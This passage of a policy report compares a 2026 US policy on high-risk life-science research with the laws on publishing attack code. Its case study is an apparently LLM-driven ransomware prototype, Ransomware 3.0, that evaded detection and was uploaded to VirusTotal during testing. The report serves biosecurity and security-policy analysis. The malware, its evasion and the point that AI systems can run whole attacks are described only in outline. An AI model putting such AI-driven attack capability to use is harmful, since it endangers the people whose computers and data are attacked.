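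A five-year ban could force a laboratory to close, so researchers have a strong reason to report borderline projects or avoid them. Reporting would help the review body find risky work, but it could also fill the queue with harmless projects. Avoidance would be harder to notice, because there is no record of the grant applications that scientists decide not to write.

### The publication paragraph

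The policy has one paragraph on publication, which is mostly advice to journals. The table also includes two related provisions from elsewhere in the document.

| Provision | Who it applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the precautions taken, any funding conditions on handling information, and the review status in the cover letter | Authors | Required if the journal advises authors to identify such research |
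| Follow the information-sharing measures in the approved plan | Researchers whose projects the review body has examined | Required as a condition of funding |
| Avoid public release of information that compromises national security or the safety and security of research | Institutions | Required, but with no procedure |
| Set up a review process for papers on potential DGOF research | Journals and other outlets | They "should consider" it |
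| Review such papers more strictly than others | Editors | They "could consider" it |

Authors have no duty to describe dual-use concerns in a cover letter if the journal does not ask about them. The policy does not require them to get government approval for a paper, and it has no authority over journals. In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's biosecurity office says that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

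The approved plan is the strongest control over publication. It can include telling a journal about the research before submitting a paper, along with other "information sharing management". An agency could use that phrase to require any of the board's four options, but the policy doesn't list them or explain how to choose among them, so researchers who want help choosing still have to use the older guidance.

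Some dangerous results could fall outside the plan. If a team doing apparently ordinary research finds that its virus has become more transmissible, the team must stop and report this, but the policy has no specific rule on whether the team may publish what it has already learned. The institution's general duty to avoid releasing dangerous information might apply, but the institution would have to work out for itself what that duty requires.

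### Computational research and the 2025 workshop

The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a model or using one to design a new virus, unless the work involves an entity of concern. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. A US team could therefore publish a design for a more transmissible virus without breaking the funding prohibition, but would need review, or might be refused funding, if it planned to make the virus.

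Computational biologists who apply for federal money apparently still have to assess their projects and sign the attestation, because the policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics. A new government group will monitor developments in AI and biology. For now, decisions about releasing biological models and data depend largely on voluntary measures, or on proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels.

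The National Academies held a workshop on publishing such research in April 2025, a month before the executive order. The National Science Foundation funded it, and about 250 people from universities, companies, government and publishing attended. According to the National Academies, participants noted that computational work usually poses no danger by itself, but that a harmless-looking model can become dangerous when someone combines it with other tools or data.

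Many participants wanted a tiered system, with open release for most work and stricter checks for the small share that poses a serious risk. They also wanted those checks to start well before publication. Imperiale said "the publication stage is way too late", partly because authors can keep trying journals until one accepts their paper. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen for dangerous material and give riskier papers more review, but need more resources and a clearer idea of what to look for.

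Participants disagreed about how far a tiered system could work. Sever pointed out that researchers can release a little first and then decide how much more to reveal. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory answered that this is hard with a biological design system, because a person either has access to it or does not. He also doubted that anyone could control a tool after giving it to the first outsider. Remote access would avoid part of that problem.

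They also disagreed about who should run the system. Researchers understand their own models best, but Imperiale thought they tend to be optimistic about their work and unaware of its risks. He had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the advisory board. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a data repository whose staff check every submission, argued that researchers should not have to build or manage an access system. Funders could require such a system, but Brase doubted that government funders had the expertise to design it without help.

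Some of these ideas appear in the July 2026 policy, which starts review before funding and covers risks from information. But its review applies to the making of biological agents, whereas the workshop was about publishing computer models and data. Participants suggested registering computational projects in advance, labelling models with their capabilities and setting up a body to advise on difficult cases. The policy includes none of these measures for purely computational work.

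### Reactions to the new policy

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the policy in the Wall Street Journal by arguing that some kinds of research are too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency that would review risky projects before any federal department funded them, as the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports. The new review body does some of the work Paul proposed for that agency, but a future administration could abolish it more easily than an agency created by law.

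Not all scientists who favour stricter control are satisfied. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter rules and cautiously supported the 2025 order, said the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The effects depend largely on how agencies interpret a substantial risk. A narrow reading would let dangerous projects through as merely potential DGOF, while a broad one would stop ordinary work on infectious disease.

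The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy's broad categories would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer the government to invest in safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

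The pause that began in 2025 gives some support to the fear of overreach. After the executive order, NIH suspended projects it thought might be DGOF research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that NIH paused 40 projects and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH also paused some research on antibodies. Such projects can fit the list of outcomes, since scientists often study how bacteria become resistant to drugs, but few seem likely to start an epidemic. However, NIH made these decisions before the new policy existed, and the review body may clear some of the projects.

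The policy leaves a large gap because it does not prohibit DGOF research that uses only private money. Prohibiting that research would require a new law. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report such work once a year, but a company with no federal money does not have to report anything. The government only encourages the company to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so could make it harder to win federal funding later.

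### Implementation by December 2026

The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines for agencies were 18 October to establish the review body and 17 November to publish detailed guidance and the lists of foreign entities. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities, appoint a contact and begin annual training.

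It is unclear whether the agencies met their deadlines. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would remain paused until its own requirements were in place, and it was still saying so on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page in September. Projects that NIH suspended in mid-2025 may therefore have waited well over a year for a review that is supposed to take 90 days.

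Universities also have to prepare under unclear instructions. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one part of the policy requires a review entity only at institutions whose research might be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. The policy also gives two deadlines for agency guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. A small college that does no work on dangerous pathogens can't tell from the text whether it needs a five-person committee by January.

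## How rules for attack code compare with rules for dual-use biology

The July 2026 policy applies only to research with biological agents, so a team that uses a federal grant to write malware does not have to attest to anything under it. No other DURC policy covers attack code either. Some binding laws apply to such code, but most of them regulate breaking into computers or sending technology abroad. China's rules are the main exception because they restrict publication directly.

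### What the law requires before publication

| Law | Whom it binds | What a researcher must do before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States | Nothing, if everything becomes public; check for a licence before sharing an unpublished attack tool or method |
| Computer-misuse laws | Everyone | Get permission before testing other people's systems; in Britain, also consider whether criminals are likely to use a released tool |
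| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Nothing |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | People and companies in China that find, collect or publish flaws | Wait for a fix or get an official assessment; publish no attack tools |
| China's October 2026 draft export list | Chinese exporters of listed AI technology | Register some transfers abroad; it is unclear whether a first publication counts |

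US export rules define "intrusion software" as code that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, explains in *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that they do not control exploits themselves, even unpublished ones, although separate rules may cover military exploits. They do control software specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. An American researcher can therefore usually email a working exploit to a colleague abroad without a licence, but may need one to send unpublished notes on how to write an exploit.

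Published software and knowledge fall outside these controls. Researchers can also send a foreign vendor an exploit and an explanation of it without a licence, even if both sides agree never to publish. This exemption applies only when the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair, so it doesn't cover sending the exploit to a university colleague who only wants to study the method.

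The exclusion for fundamental research, which applies to results that researchers intend to publish, may cover that colleague. But according to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a result can become subject to export controls once its creators decide to restrict it. The rules thus have the same perverse effect on attack tools as on dangerous biology. A team can post a malware generator publicly without a licence, but may need one to share it privately with a few people it has checked.

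Most private sharing is still allowed under eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, a section of the US export regulations that gives a general permission with exceptions. If the controls covered an American team's unpublished generator, the team could normally send the code to a university in Germany or give it to a Chinese student in its own laboratory. It would generally need a licence to send the code to a software company in China, a Chinese government research institute or anyone in Iran. The general permission also doesn't apply if the team has reason to know that the recipient will use the code to break into systems without their owners' consent. A team that runs managed access therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to record who its applicants are and what they plan to do.

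Under BIS rules, research that a team voluntarily submits for government review still counts as intended for publication if the team releases it in line with the review. A university group could therefore show officials a dangerous result first, as AI companies did with their cryptography findings, and still keep the exclusion for what it later publishes.

Computer-misuse laws mainly punish attacks. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one intentionally by sending it malicious code. Publishing an exploit is not in itself an offence under the act. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes it a crime to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a computer-misuse offence. Prosecutors are supposed to consider whether the tool has legitimate uses, but a researcher who releases working ransomware and predicts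 in the paper that criminals will adopt it has given them written evidence of that belief.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A researcher's test on a laboratory machine does not trigger these duties, because only malicious exploitation counts. But a researcher who sends a manufacturer evidence of real attacks should expect government agencies to know about the flaw within a day.

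China's 2021 rules come closest to a review before publication. A finder may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must discuss it with the vendor and report to two ministries, which assess the case first. The finder must publish protective measures along with the flaw, may not release tools made for attacks, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. Vendors must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days.

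These rules also give the Chinese government early knowledge of unpatched flaws, and Western security analysts suspect that its intelligence agencies use those flaws. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of a huge number of programs, and followed normal coordinated disclosure by reporting it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry.

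In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls that cover biology and attack code in the same list. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to a ministry interview published by Xinhua (2026), the draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, along with technology involving disease-causing microbes. It would restrict, but not ban, the export of AI technology that helps people find software flaws. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

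The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or academic papers have already made public. The draft is less clear about first publication. The ministry promises nearly immediate licences for releasing AI technology as open source, but does not say whether this includes technology on the banned list. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance if they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license its use abroad. A Chinese team that wants to post a new malware generator under an open-source licence would be wise to ask the ministry first.

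### The two systems side by side

The table compares the US policy for biology with the rules that an American team faces when it releases attack code.

| Question | Dual-use biology | Attack code |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A risk of one of seven outcomes, together with serious consequences for society | No general trigger; submitting a paper, studying people or exporting an unpublished tool can each trigger a separate check |
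| When does it happen? | Before funding, and again if the work changes | Usually after the team has finished the work |
| Who decides? | The funding agency, advised by a national panel | The team; a conference can reject the paper but cannot stop its release |
| What can be withheld? | Whatever the approved plan requires | Whatever the team chooses, if it accepts a possible penalty from reviewers and export rules on private sharing |
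| What penalty follows? | Loss of federal funding, a ban of up to five years, and possible damages for false statements | Rejection or removal of the code; criminal penalties for illegal exports or attacks |
| Does it cover privately funded work? | Mostly not, though institutions with federal life-science money must report it | Export and computer-misuse laws apply whoever pays |

The biology policy's trigger for review would be hard to copy for code. One of its seven outcomes is helping a biological agent evade detection, and evading detection is the stated aim of every study of adversarial malware, so a literal translation would cover that whole branch of security research. Reviewers would also face far more cases, since hundreds of security papers a year report flaws, while the older biology rules sent only three projects to high-level review. A policy for code would have to rely almost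 entirely on the other half of the test, how serious the consequences would be, and reviewers have little agreed basis for judging that.

Biology's rules are clearly better on timing and independence, because they require researchers to defend a risky project to outsiders while they can still change the experiment. In security research, outsiders with any power over the project often don't review it until the attack works, the paper is written and the team wants credit for it.

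Penalties in both fields fit the conduct poorly. A biologist can lose years of funding for honestly failing to recognise a danger. An American team that carelessly publishes a working attack tool would probably face no government penalty, even if criminals used it, yet the same team could be prosecuted for privately sending the tool to the wrong person without a licence.

Laws on attack code apply to companies and hobbyists as well as universities, but they seldom address publication. A privately funded laboratory can stay outside the biology policy, even though that policy directly addresses the most dangerous work.

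### How the hazards differ

Some of these differences make sense. Delaying publication of a software flaw gives the vendor time to patch it, but nobody can patch the human body or recall a spreading virus, so biologists have more reason to avoid creating some agents at all. The contrast is weaker for ransomware and for jailbreaks of downloaded models, because there is no patch to wait for in those cases either.

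Attack code also takes less work to use after publication than dangerous biology research does. Someone who reads a dangerous biology paper still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a DNA company may refuse their order. Code can be copied for free and may run immediately. The decision to release therefore matters more for code, since there may be no later chance to intervene. But most malware does less damage than a pandemic could, and its victims can often restore their files from backups.

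Attackers also have plenty of malware already, so reviewing every release would take up scarce experts' time for little benefit. A flu virus that spreads easily between people and kills many of them would be a new danger to the whole world. The closest equivalents in computing are rarer tools and techniques, such as a method of breaking widely used encryption or a generator whose malware gets past most antivirus products.

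The experiment itself is also more dangerous in biology, because a virus can infect a laboratory worker before anything is written about it. Malware on an isolated machine harms nobody until a copy gets out. Self-spreading code run on a live network is an exception. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to spread quietly across the internet. A design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly, and it disabled thousands of them. Morris became the first person convicted by a jury under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Requiring prior approval for such experiments would be easier to justify than requiring it for every malware paper.

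### Ransomware 3.0 under the biology policy

Raz and colleagues at New York University built Ransomware 3.0, a prototype that a team member uploaded to VirusTotal during testing. If the July 2026 policy had been in force at the time and had covered malicious programs as well as biological agents, it would have applied to the team, because they acknowledge grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

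| Step | Likely result | Would it have prevented the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation before the grant | Probably no concern reported, since the NSF grant appears older than the idea | No |
| Continuous evaluation | The team stops once it plans to build ransomware, and assesses the risk with its university | Only by leading to the later steps |
| Classification | The work loses federal funding, goes to review or continues as before | Yes, if it loses funding and the team gives up |
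| Plan to reduce risk | Written limits on the program's design and on who receives it | Probably |
| National review | A wait of about 90 days while experts examine the plan | Perhaps, if they notice a gap in it |
| Yearly check | Takes place months after the upload | No |
| Publication advice | A cover letter, if a journal asks for one | No, because the upload happened during testing |

The attestation would probably have failed because researchers can spend a grant on ideas they did not have when they applied. The NSF grant's number suggests an application from about 2020, when language models could not have run such an attack. The policy requires continued evaluation of a project to catch changes like this, but that depends on the team recognising the danger.

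The classification would have been contentious. Raz and colleagues found that the program avoided the bursts of file activity that security products often use to recognise ransomware, which fits the outcome of evading detection. But the prototype was well short of a finished criminal tool. Under the U.S. Government policy, researchers are to consider "informational" risks, and an information hazard counts as a possible serious consequence. A strict reviewer could therefore have refused federal funding because criminals might learn a new method from the paper. A more lenient one could have cited the paper's advice for defenders or the prototype's limits and let the work continue under a plan.

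The plan would have been the most useful step. It could have listed who could receive the program, required approval for any upload, and required the program to shut down unless it found a file that existed only on the team's test machines. Someone could remove that check, as criminals removed the safeguard in Hidden Tear, but an analyst who opened the uploaded file would have seen at once that it was an experiment. The check would have worked even if a team member had forgotten the rule on uploads.

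The national review would have added little to this and taken much longer. OpenAI released the models used in the team's tests on 5 August 2025, and ESET announced its discovery three weeks later. A 90-day review would have delayed the tests until at least November. That delay would be reasonable for research on a virus that could start a pandemic, but hard to justify for a prototype whose main problem a colleague could have spotted in an afternoon.

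The penalties could also have backfired. If reviewers had later decided that the team should have recognised the work as prohibited, the researchers and their university could have lost the equivalent of life-science funding for up to five years over a file that harmed nobody. Such a penalty gives researchers a reason to plan carefully, but also to stay quiet when a security company finds their file. The NYU team came forward within days, which let ESET correct its account.

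### Proposals to extend this kind of review to computing

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024), Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed applying the DURC framework to large language models. They argued that its criteria could be rewritten for AI, and that doing so would also make the public more aware of the risks. Their case draws on the fact that in both fields the same result can serve medicine or defence and also help someone cause serious harm. But language models have so many uses that it is harder to identify which studies deserve concern than to list dangerous experiments in biology.

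Some institutions already review computing research at an earlier stage. Stanford University began requiring applicants for certain internal AI grants to describe their project's risks to society and discuss them with a panel before receiving the money. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, reported on the first 41 proposals. Of the researchers surveyed, 58 per cent said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers suggest that a review before funding can change projects without driving researchers away. They are self-reports about a broad range of AI projects, however, so they don't show that the process prevents misuse.

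Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is extending its reviews for dual-use biology to computational research, according to the laboratory's Jim Brase in *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), a chapter of the National Academies' record of the 2025 workshop. Most of the laboratory's projects mix computing with experiments, so its staff decide almost daily whether to release data or models. But Brase said they lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently. Universities may find this even harder, since most have far less experience of sensitive research than Livermore.

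Critics of broad rules for attack code can point to the history of export controls. In 2013 the roughly 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, decided to control tools for intrusion software. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rules in 2015, companies, members of Congress and academics warned that these would obstruct security research and the response to attacks. The United States then renegotiated with the other countries, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*. In 2017 the countries agreed on narrower terms, including the exemption for reporting flaws, and BIS adopted them in 2021. Officials took eight years to produce a rule that protected the people who fix software, and a new review policy could repeat the original mistake if its drafters don't consult those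 people first.

Computing research is also easier to move than laboratory biology. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative told the workshop that computational data are portable in a way that laboratory capabilities are not, so people could avoid controls by working in another country. A programmer needs only a laptop and a cloud account, whereas a virologist can't easily move a high-security laboratory. Strict national rules could therefore push some work abroad without reducing it. University teams are less likely to move than companies and independent researchers because their salaries and students keep them in place.

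A condition on government funding would miss much of the most powerful work. In biology, the government pays for a large share of the research it worries about. In AI, private companies build the strongest models, and they found the recent cryptographic weaknesses without a government grant. A rule for universities alone would burden the people who publish most openly and leave the companies to regulate themselves.

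Covering everyone would require a law, and in the United States the First Amendment would limit what that law could restrict. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Some restrictions on code can still be legal, but a rule requiring official permission before publication would be much harder to defend in court than a condition that researchers accept with a grant.

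Officials may also be the wrong people to judge. Patangay told the workshop that funders are less able to assess the risks of a system than the researchers who build it. A government reviewer also has a conflict of interest if another part of the same government wants to use the flaw. China's 2021 rules and the NSA's role in the cryptography findings both raise this problem. An independent panel could reduce it, but only if its members did not have to pass unpublished flaws to intelligence agencies.

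These objections are strong against reviewing all attack research but weaker against a narrow rule. One workshop participant said that "the strongest mitigation strategies should be limited to the most serious threats." A funder could apply that principle by requiring a plan only for projects that build self-spreading malware, tools that defeat most current defences, or AI systems that can carry out whole attacks unaided. The plan would cover where the code may run, who may receive it and when the team may publish, and an outside expert would approve it within a few weeks. The rule would have covered Ransomware 3.0, which describes an AI system that carries out whole attacks, but not most papers that report an ordinary software flaw.
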